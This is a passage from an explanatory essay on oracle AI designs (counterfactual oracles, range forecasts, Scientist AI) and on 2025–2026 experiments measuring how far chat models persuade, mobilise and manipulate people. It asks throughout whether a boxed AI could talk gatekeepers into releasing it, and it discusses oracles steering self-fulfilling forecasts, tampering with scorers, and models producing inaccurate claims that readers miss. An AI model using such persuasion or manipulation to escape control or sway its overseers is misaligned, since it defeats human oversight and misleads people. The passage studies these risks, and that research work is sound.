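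Oesterheld and colleagues also describe training methods that don't reward influence. In one, the trainer repeatedly publishes a forecast, sees how likely the outcome then is, and moves the forecast to match. The model gets no credit for having changed the outcome. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 10% moves to 5% and stays there, while one that starts at 30% moves to 98%. The model ends up accurate and has not chosen the run for its own benefit, but whether the bank survives depends on where training happened to start.

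### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, makes manipulation worthless instead of impossible. It works as follows.

1. The operators ask a question that events will later settle, such as whether the bank will suffer a run this month.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read its answer.
3. Usually, the operators give the oracle a score of zero, shut it down and only then read the answer.
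4. Occasionally, say one time in a hundred, a random draw tells the system to hide the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.

The oracle's expected score is therefore 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (its expected score when the answer is hidden). Only hidden answers count toward its score, and they can't affect the outcome because nobody sees them. The oracle scores best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its forecast. Since it doesn't know which answers the system will hide, it has to give this forecast every time, including the 99% of cases where people read it.

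In the bank example, the chance of a run with no forecast is 6%, so the oracle forecasts 6%. Its expected loss when the forecast is hidden is 0.0564. Forecasting 98% would raise that loss to 0.9028, because runs are rare when the forecast is hidden. Writing an answer to persuade readers to release it would not help the oracle either, because people could read the answer only after the oracle had received its score of zero.

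Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in machine learning terms. The system learns continually, but only from randomly chosen occasions when its output affects nobody. Because it can't tell these occasions from the others, its behaviour on them is a fair sample of its behaviour in general. Unlike a low-bandwidth oracle, it can give answers of any length, provided a machine can score them.

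### Limits of the counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle predicts a world in which nobody reads its answer, but people usually read it. This hardly matters in the bank example, where the oracle predicts a 6% chance, depositors stay calm, and the true chance is 5%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small experiment in which publishing a prediction changed the outcome. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's prediction was public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 with no prediction, and for which the network predicted 6, therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A self-consistent prediction, one that matched the resulting profit, would have been 10.5. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden,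 but its error when they were public never went away.

Heitzig objects to the whole approach because people who consult an oracle know that they will read the answer, so a forecast that assumes they won't is about the wrong world. This objection is good when somebody wants to know what will actually happen, but weaker when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A forecast of what will happen if nobody is warned is what they need, because it gives them a chance to prevent it.

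Even so, a counterfactual oracle can do harm without any motive to. Suppose the bank is in worse shape, and the chance of a run with no forecast is 30%. The oracle forecasts 30%, which is above the level at which depositors panic, so publishing the forecast causes a run. If the operators had shown it only to a regulator, the regulator might have used it to arrange an emergency loan. The oracle's answer is the same in both cases, so what happens to the bank depends on who reads it.

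The scoring also restricts what people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden, so that the automatic system can compare the answer with a result. Questions about the distant future are awkward because the score takes so long to arrive. The AI also learns only from questions whose answers are hidden. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, the operators have to ask about a hundred questions for each one the AI learns from, and they never see that answer.

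The design can also fail if there are other forecasters. If an answer is hidden and the operators ask a second oracle the same question and read its reply, the first oracle is no longer predicting a world without forecasts. Rubi and Johannes expect that operators would be tempted to do something like this, because they would still want to know the answer. They also describe two companies that each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices, so people can still read one company's answer when the other's is hidden.

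The same thing could happen with the bank if two newspapers each published forecasts from their own counterfactual oracle. If one oracle forecasts 98%, depositors panic whether or not the other's answer is hidden, so 98% is the best answer for the other oracle too. Both could settle on 98%, each correctly predicting the effect of the other's forecast, or they could equally well settle on 5%. Neither oracle would gain by changing only its own answer, and neither would have tried to cause a run.

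Training might also produce a system whose goal differs from what the scoring rewards but happens to score well. This is partly why Wei Dai thinks Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call their designs safe. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objects that the automatic scorer is a physical machine, which a capable system might tamper with. He thinks relying on a scorer that is very hard to tamper with has the same weakness as relying on a strong box. Wei Dai replies that the risk seems much smaller when the scorer only compares a stored answer with an independently recorded outcome. That seems right for present purposes, provided nobody looks at the stored answer early.

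### Removing the choice between forecasts

Later designs let people read the forecast and act on it, but are meant to stop the oracle from using this influence for its own ends. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) acknowledges that even a purely predictive AI may in effect be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. Heitzig thinks this freedom is the real problem, because people consult an oracle so that its answer will influence what they do.

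Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range instead of a single number, using a rule that gives it no choice about the range. In simple cases, one end is the chance of the event with no forecast. The other is the self-consistent forecast that people would reach if they started from that chance and kept publishing forecasts and correcting them. In the original bank example, the two ends are 6% and 5%, so the oracle can't report 98%, however much easier that outcome would be to predict.

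But the rule gives a reassuring forecast only when the chance with no forecast is low. For the weaker bank, where that chance is 30%, it gives a range from 30% to 98%, which would alarm depositors. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version that must include every self-consistent forecast. For the original bank, it gives a range from 5% to 98%, which is of little use to anyone deciding whether to withdraw their savings.

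Another proposal, in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), has forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one can gain only what another loses. A forecaster that brings about a more predictable outcome helps its rival as much as itself, so it gains nothing by doing so. This wouldn't work if the forecasters colluded.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, instead ask the oracle for conditional forecasts. If a forecast of a patient's survival affects the outcome only through the doctor's choice of treatment, the oracle can give a separate forecast for each treatment, and reading them won't make any of them false. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules can still fail to elicit correct conditional forecasts, and suggest two ways to address this. Their approach is less useful for the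 bank, because there the oracle has to predict how depositors will react to the forecast itself.

The most ambitious of these designs is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed set of data and never rewarding it for anything that happens because of its answers. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own forecasts, but training gives it no reason to prefer one effect to another. When several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, separate software chooses between them using written rules that outsiders can audit. A rule that favoured the least harmful forecast would choose 5% for the bank, so the people who wrote the rule would still be influencing the depositors.

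Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is low if dangerous predictors are rare among the possible ones and training doesn't favour them. They give reasons to expect both, mainly that serious harm would require many coordinated errors and that nothing in the training rewards such coordination. But they have not yet specified a complete system on which to test this. Their proof also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse accurate answers, both of which can happen even if an oracle has no motive to manipulate anyone.

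## Experiments on changing opinions by text, 2025 and 2026

Removing an oracle's motive to manipulate people is worthwhile only if its text could sway them. The AI-box games are weak evidence that it could. Since 2025, researchers have run much larger experiments in which real chat models try to change people's opinions, mostly about politics. These experiments come fairly close to measuring persuasion in the narrow sense, since the researchers choose the position that the model argues for and many participants initially oppose it.

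### How to measure a change of opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest of these experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political statements. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 twice. Between the two ratings, most of them had a text conversation with a model instructed to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid.

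The size of the effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end:

effect = average rating after persuasion − average rating in the control group.

If people who talked to the model finish at an average of 59 and the control group finishes at 50, the effect is 9 percentage points. The control group accounts for the fact that people's answers can change when they answer the same question twice, even without talking to the model.

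An effect of 9 pp is an average, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. The average would be the same if every participant moved by 9 points or if one in ten moved by 90 and the rest stayed put. In the first case, someone who goes from 20 to 29 still disagrees with the statement. The difference would matter a great deal to a boxed AI. If it shifts every gatekeeper slightly, it may never get out, but if it completely converts one gatekeeper in ten, it only has to wait for the right one.

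### What made the models more persuasive

The Science experiments varied the models and their instructions. The table shows how much each change added to the typical effect of 7 to 10 percentage points.

| What the researchers compared | Gain in effect |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 pp |
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.6 pp |
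| Ten times as much computation in a model's initial training | 1.6 pp |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 pp |
| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 pp |
| Extra training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 0.6 pp |
| A prompt asking for facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 pp |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 pp |

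The extra training that worked was applied to a second model and left the chat model unchanged. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train this second model to predict how far a given reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, the chat model drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same study, reports that this raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no clear difference.

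The researchers also tried eight prompts. The best one, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques well regarded by campaigners did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's own values.

Personalisation helped surprisingly little, adding no more than 1 percentage point in any version. The researchers gave models a participant's initial rating and written reasons, and in some versions also nine facts such as age, gender and party. This is much less than a housemate knows, so the experiments don't settle what an AI could do with fuller knowledge of its reader. The difference may explain the apparent conflict with the AI-box game in which Ra beat a housemate.

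These results make it harder to use a test of persuasiveness to set an upper limit on the harm from a text-only system. The same model can score several points higher with a different prompt or modest additions to the system. A tester would have to find the most persuasive combination, and somebody else might later find a better one. Hackenburg and his colleagues estimated that combining the most effective conditions in their data would have an average effect of 15.9 percentage points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

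The second figure covers people not already inclined to agree, who are the people the persuasion claim is about. The scale partly explains it, because someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points, while someone who starts at 20 can rise by 80. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who disagree simply hold on to their views.

### More facts, less accuracy

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 percentage points in persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when prompted to give facts, and fewer than 10 with other prompts.

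Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy fell when the prompt asked for facts. It fell from 78% to 62% for that version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the most persuasive combination of conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

Fabrication does not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers explicitly told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. A false claim can still do damage, whether or not it was the one that changed the reader's mind.

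A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its effect on people's opinions remained.

### Why earlier studies found no advantage over people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, also published in December 2025, found that models were on average no better at persuading than humans. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was g = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, where g is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, g = 0.02 would be a gap of half a point.

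This is consistent with the Science study, which compared persuasion by a model to no persuasion at all. The meta-analysis compared models to human persuaders, so a difference of zero means that models did about as well as people, who can be quite persuasive.

The meta-analysis is harder to reconcile with the later experiments in which models clearly beat people, probably mostly because its evidence is older. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven tested a single written message, which the Science study found to be less persuasive than a conversation. The 12 results also varied much more than chance would explain, so the average hides real differences between studies. Neither the model nor the format clearly explained those differences on its own. When the meta-analysis considered both together with the topic, single messages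 did much worse than conversations, but this result may not hold up because it came from estimating six numbers from 12 data points.

Two experiments by overlapping teams give a better idea of how the persuasiveness of models changed. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested an earlier Claude model and found no significant difference between it and human campaigning. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used a similar set-up with newer models from four companies and found that they were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. The models raised support for letting immigrants without legal status qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. The models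 shifted opinion against a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. A technical fault left the video page for this issue blank, so the researchers used the earlier study to estimate the video's effect at 5.9 points.

These figures count people on one side of a question, so they are not comparable with the average ratings in the Science study. The chatbots typically wrote over 600 words across seven turns, while the videos lasted a minute at most, so some of the models' lead may reflect the extra time. The prompt asking for facts did not make every model more persuasive. GPT-4.1 had an effect of 12.7 pp with that prompt, compared with 17.1 pp with a plain one, so the link between facts and persuasion may depend on the model.

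### AI against expert persuaders

Unlike these earlier studies, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched AI against highly skilled human persuaders, using the same format and the same amount of time. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people who were the targets of persuasion. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and a revised version in November added a follow-up survey.

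Each participant chatted by text with either a person or one of six models, without being told which. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were prompted to give facts and evidence. In the first three experiments, the conversations were each about one of ten UK policy positions and typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

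The researchers sought skilled opponents. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth back. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

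| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The AI models' effect was about 13 percentage points (pp). They were more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten policy issues, and their lead was larger among people who had started out opposed. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, the highest was 9.9 pp, which was 4 pp below the AI in the same experiments. The AI's lead therefore doesn't seem to result from averaging the best human persuaders with weaker ones.

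The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters, 43 of whom returned for two four-hour sessions with a training tool. The tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters then wrote longer messages with about 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1 pp, which could easily be chance. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 pp before coaching and 4.1 pp after.

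Limiting some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed eliminated their lead over the coached debaters (0.0 pp, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and began replying in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants also rated the limited models much lower on the strength of their arguments and on how much they had learned from them, while their enjoyment of the conversation fell only about half as much.

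This suggests that the AI won mainly by saying more, rather than by making especially clever arguments or appealing to people's feelings. The platform may have exaggerated the AI's advantage, because the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Canvassers and debaters also normally work by speaking, so a typed chat kept them from using some of their skills, although it is the right test for a text-only interface.

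Operators could impose a similar limit on a real system, and the low-bandwidth oracle is an extreme version of this idea. But the limit in this experiment only reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of a well-prepared champion debater, and the AI still shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points.

### Donations, and what was left after ten months

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity competed with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the AI an extra 21.3p. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

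Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a post for the research group Forethought, that the study substantially overstates this result, since giving away pennies from a bonus may have little to do with how people make real donations. The money was real, but participants had only just been promised it and could lose at most a pound. The experiment does show that a model can influence more than survey answers, but it gives little idea of what would happen with larger sums.

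In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. A median of ten months after the conversation, 2,782 people from the first three experiments gave their opinions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

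The follow-up makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, because few people would keep that up for ten months. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained by then, compared with well over a third after one month in the Science study, although the models and issues were different. Such fading could be decisive for an election campaign that starts early, but it offers almost no protection against a boxed AI, since opening the box can't be undone.

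### Inaccurate claims and the reader as a safeguard

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether participants in the 2026 experiments noticed false claims. An automatic system counted the inaccurate claims in each conversation, and participants rated how far they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and this suspicion was r = 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means suspicion rose exactly in step with inaccuracy. Inaccuracy therefore statistically accounted for a quarter of one percent of the variation in suspicion (r² = 0.0025).

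People who had read many inaccurate claims were also just as likely to feel they had learned a lot. The total number of claims predicted a persuader's success better than the number of accurate claims did.

This matters because, under the persuasion claim, the reader's ability to refuse to act on the text is a safeguard. Some refusals don't depend on checking facts. A guard who won't open a cell whatever the prisoner says doesn't need to find the flaw in the prisoner's story. But an engineer who asks an AI whether a dam can safely hold another metre of water has no objection to raising the water level as such, and will refuse only on noticing something wrong with the answer. If people are as bad at noticing errors as these participants were, the safeguard is weak when nothing about the proposed act looks alarming.

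The pace of the conversations probably made the claims harder to evaluate. Participants received about 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, while also reading the rest of the text and typing their replies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Participants could inspect any one of these claims, but hardly all of them. It is debatable whether this still counts as honest persuasion, particularly when a model produces the claims without regard to whether they are true.

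The correlation of r = 0.05 may understate how well readers can spot errors. Nobody had asked the participants to look for errors, and they lost nothing by missing them. The automatic fact-checker must also have made mistakes, which would push the correlation towards zero. The engineer in the example would know about dams, could look things up and might ask a colleague. Operators who want readers to act as a safeguard should probably require checks like these, because people don't seem to check claims in their heads while chatting.

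### Evidence from outside the laboratory

One experiment tested AI persuasion on people who had not signed up for a study, and became notorious for it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people describe an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts pretended to belong to, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments, but said that the subject was important enough to justify it and that they had checked each comment for harmful content. A university ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

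Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments in about four months and received 137 deltas, roughly one for every 13 comments. The researchers, quoted in PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, said this made the AI three to six times more persuasive than humans. Linch puts the AI at the 98th percentile of the forum's users.

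These readers were not paid and did not know that they were in an experiment, so the study avoids one of the main complaints about survey studies. But the forum was an easy place to persuade people, because everyone who posts there has asked for counterarguments and loses nothing by awarding a delta. The researchers also didn't randomly assign posts to human and AI commenters, and some of the AI's success may have come from its invented life stories. Linch counts the lying in the study's favour, since anyone using AI to influence people for harmful ends would presumably lie too.

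Outside such forums, AI persuasion has been hard to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for it in the US midterm elections of November 2026. One campaign that had a chatbot text voters reported that only 1.7% replied. Of those who did, between 10% and 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or two to three of every thousand voters contacted. Tadepalli concludes that the studies' results do not carry over to the real world, because study volunteers, unlike voters, have already agreed to pay attention. Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly argued that people must receive a message before they can accept it, and that it is difficult to get large numbers of people to talk to a political chatbot.

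This is a good argument about elections, but it does not apply well to boxed AI. A gatekeeper's job is to read what the AI writes, and people who consult an oracle have asked it a question, so both pay attention from the start, as the volunteers did. If the main obstacle to AI persuasion is that people won't listen, these readers don't present that obstacle.

### The distance from opinions to dangerous acts

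A gatekeeper also differs from these volunteers, who were strangers to the persuader, chose to take part and, in the 2026 study, received about £12 an hour. For some issues in the Science study, researchers chose positions with moderate public support so that opinions would have room to move. Many participants had probably never thought much about the positions they rated, whereas a gatekeeper would normally have decided in advance to refuse.

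Participants also faced no consequences for changing a rating on a policy question from 47 to 60, and the most demanding act in these studies was giving up a pound. Some experiments have involved opinions that people care about more. In one that Tadepalli describes, models talked to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertising. But even a vote is a small, lawful act on which reasonable people differ. Someone who helped a dangerous AI escape, or carried out an attack for it, would have to overcome fear of punishment and moral objections that a question about the minimum wage doesn't raise. An average shift of 13 points on a policy scale can't be converted into a probability that someone would do either.

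The experiments may also understate what a capable system could do. Most participants heard from a model for 15 minutes on any one subject, and nobody has measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Apart from the Zurich team, researchers have mostly followed rules that would not bind a hostile AI, such as not inventing a personal tragedy to win sympathy. They also can't ask a model to talk a volunteer into something truly harmful. The closest they have come is to ask for small acts with real effects, such as the donation to Save the Children or, in other 2026 experiments, a signature on a petition.

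## Experiments on getting people to act, 2026

Experiments on opinions are only indirect evidence about harm, because harm depends on what people do. People can come to favour a policy without acting on it, and they can act on a view they have held for years because someone asked them to. In 2026, researchers published the first large experiments that measured actions as well as opinions.

### Signing real petitions

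Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chat models could get people to sign real petitions run by British campaigning organisations. Several of the researchers had also worked on the Science study of political opinions. The paper, released in April 2026, reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both.

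Each participant first rated their support for one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of mother pigs. About four in five then chatted with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes.

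To sign, participants who said they were willing went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and clicked a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. Compared with the neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which is roughly one extra signature for every five conversations.

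The first experiment also measured what people would give up for the organisation behind the petition. Participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate any part of it. Those who had talked to a persuasive model gave 8p more on average, or 12p more when the bonus was £2 or £4. Participants could also raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, worth about 7p, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when a single petition about child poverty was excluded.

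Finally, participants could redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The conversation increased the share who left the money with the original organisation by 11.3 percentage points. In the second experiment, where participants decided who should receive 25p, the conversation increased the share of choices that favoured the organisation by 6.1 percentage points.

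The models therefore had large effects on whether people signed a form or left a donation where it was, but small effects on whether they gave up money or effort. One reason may be that the models were instructed to get a signature. In the contest with charity canvassers, where the purpose of the conversation was to get a donation, the AI raised an extra 21p per person.

### Changing minds and mobilising the willing

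The second experiment compared eight sets of instructions, most of them based on psychological research into what gets people to act.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Rise in signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the seven strategies below | 23.7 pp |
| Planning | Get the person to settle when, where and how they would act | 21.2 pp |
| Growing commitment | Lead the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 pp |
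| Emotion | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Identity | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Evidence of impact | Show what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Facts about the issue | Make an evidence-based case for the cause | 16.2 pp |

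Giving facts about the issue had the largest effect on opinions, as in the Science study, but the smallest effect on signing the petition. It still increased signing, and the best strategy beat it by only 7.5 percentage points. The strategies differed far more in how much they changed opinions. The weakest raised support for the petition by 0.02 standard deviations and the strongest by 0.25.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was r = 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of conversation, and r = 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, how much participants said they had learned was closely correlated with the effect on opinions (r = 0.87), but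 not with the effect on signing (r = −0.15).

This evidence is weaker than it seems. With 15 and 8 data points, the usual 95% confidence intervals for the correlations run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, which left little variation to explain. A comparison between prompts in the first experiment is easier to interpret. The prompt asking for facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a set of randomly chosen persuasion prompts, but the two had almost the same effect on signing (12 and 13 percentage points).

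A further analysis suggests why the effects on opinions and signing differed. The researchers separated firm supporters, who had rated their agreement above 5 on a seven-point scale, from everyone else. Signing rose mostly among the firm supporters, while opinions moved mostly among the others, who included people who disagreed, had no view or agreed mildly. Supporters who started at 7 could not move any higher, but the researchers' check suggested that this limit did not explain the difference. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

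Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes people's minds, from mobilisation, which gets people to act on views they already hold. An opinion survey can miss much of a conversation's effect on what people do. Suppose 50 of 100 people firmly support a petition. After a neutral chat, 20 of these supporters and 5 of the others would sign it. After a persuasive chat, 36 supporters and 9 others would sign, which raises the signing rate from 25% to 45%. Supporters account for 16 of the 20 extra signatures, yet their ratings of the petition may be unchanged.

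This is awkward for the persuasion claim, whichever way "already inclined" to sign is defined. If it means that such supporters agreed with the petition, the model caused them to act without persuading them in the narrow sense, and a text-only system could presumably bring about a harmful act in the same way. If it means that they would have signed without the conversation, they were not already inclined, and the model did persuade them. The claim then holds, but only because persuasion now includes prompting a sympathetic person to act and giving them a form to fill in. Under either definition, a model that barely changes anyone's opinion might still cause many people to act, so a test of its effect on opinions can't set an upper limit on the harm it could do.

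For a boxed AI, much then depends on what its gatekeeper already wants. A gatekeeper who thinks that confining the AI is cruel may need only a reason to act today, and operators who chose this person for their stubbornness in debate would have tested for the wrong trait. A boxed AI has so few gatekeepers that it might never meet a sympathetic one, while a public chatbot has so many users that some will sympathise with almost anything. However, people who sympathise with serious violence usually hold back for reasons other than not having been asked, and an experiment with petitions doesn't test how easily a model could overcome those reasons.

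### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

Some of the strategies in the petition study, such as leading people step by step towards a pledge, come close to manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation directly in nine experiments, published in March 2026. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India, with 10,101 participants in total.

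Participants placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read a set of cards, gave their view again, and had two opportunities to act on it. Under both sets of instructions, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy. Under the explicit instructions, it was told to use specific manipulative techniques to pursue that goal. Under the non-explicit instructions, it was not told to manipulate, and it was told not to deceive the participant or make up information. The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments compared an AI's advocacy with slanted reading material.

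In the policy experiments, participants considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. They could then agree to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, which was $3 in the US and £3 in the UK. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a real bonus of $1 or £1 on their choice. They were told they could double it or lose half. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, could ask to consult a health adviser, and could give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply. The researchers had invented the petitions, charities, funds and supplements, but participants did not know this until afterwards.

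The percentages below come from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people whose first answer was against the side the AI or the cards argued for.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | AI, non-explicit instructions | AI, explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
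| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. In the finance experiments, 713 people staked money after talking to the explicitly instructed AI and 431 did not, compared with 531 and 489 after reading the cards, so the odds ratio is (713/431)/(531/489) = 1.52. With explicit instructions, the odds ratios for changing sides were 2.10 in policy, 3.44 in finance and 1.42 in health. For the six acts, they ranged from 1.07 to 1.52.

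The AI therefore influenced what people thought more than what they did. After correction for the number of comparisons, it clearly beat the cards on only two of the six acts (agreeing to sign a petition and staking money). The difference was most striking in the health experiments, where manipulative instructions got noticeably more people to switch supplements but hardly any more to pay for one. Participants in India partly showed the reverse pattern. In policy and health, they were more willing to act than the British and American participants, although their existing beliefs strengthened less.

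The effects are small compared with the 19.7 pp in the petition study, but the two studies used different comparisons. The petition study's control group read nothing about the petition, while the cards in the DeepMind study already argued for the same side as the AI. The difference between health and the other subjects is also hard to interpret. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, which the researchers suspect was partly due to its safety training. The health cards, written as product reviews, were also more persuasive than the cards in the other experiments.

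### Why manipulative wording did not predict success

The DeepMind researchers used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies under the explicit instructions and 8.8% under the non-explicit ones. Yet participants were almost equally likely to change sides, agree to sign or donate under either set.

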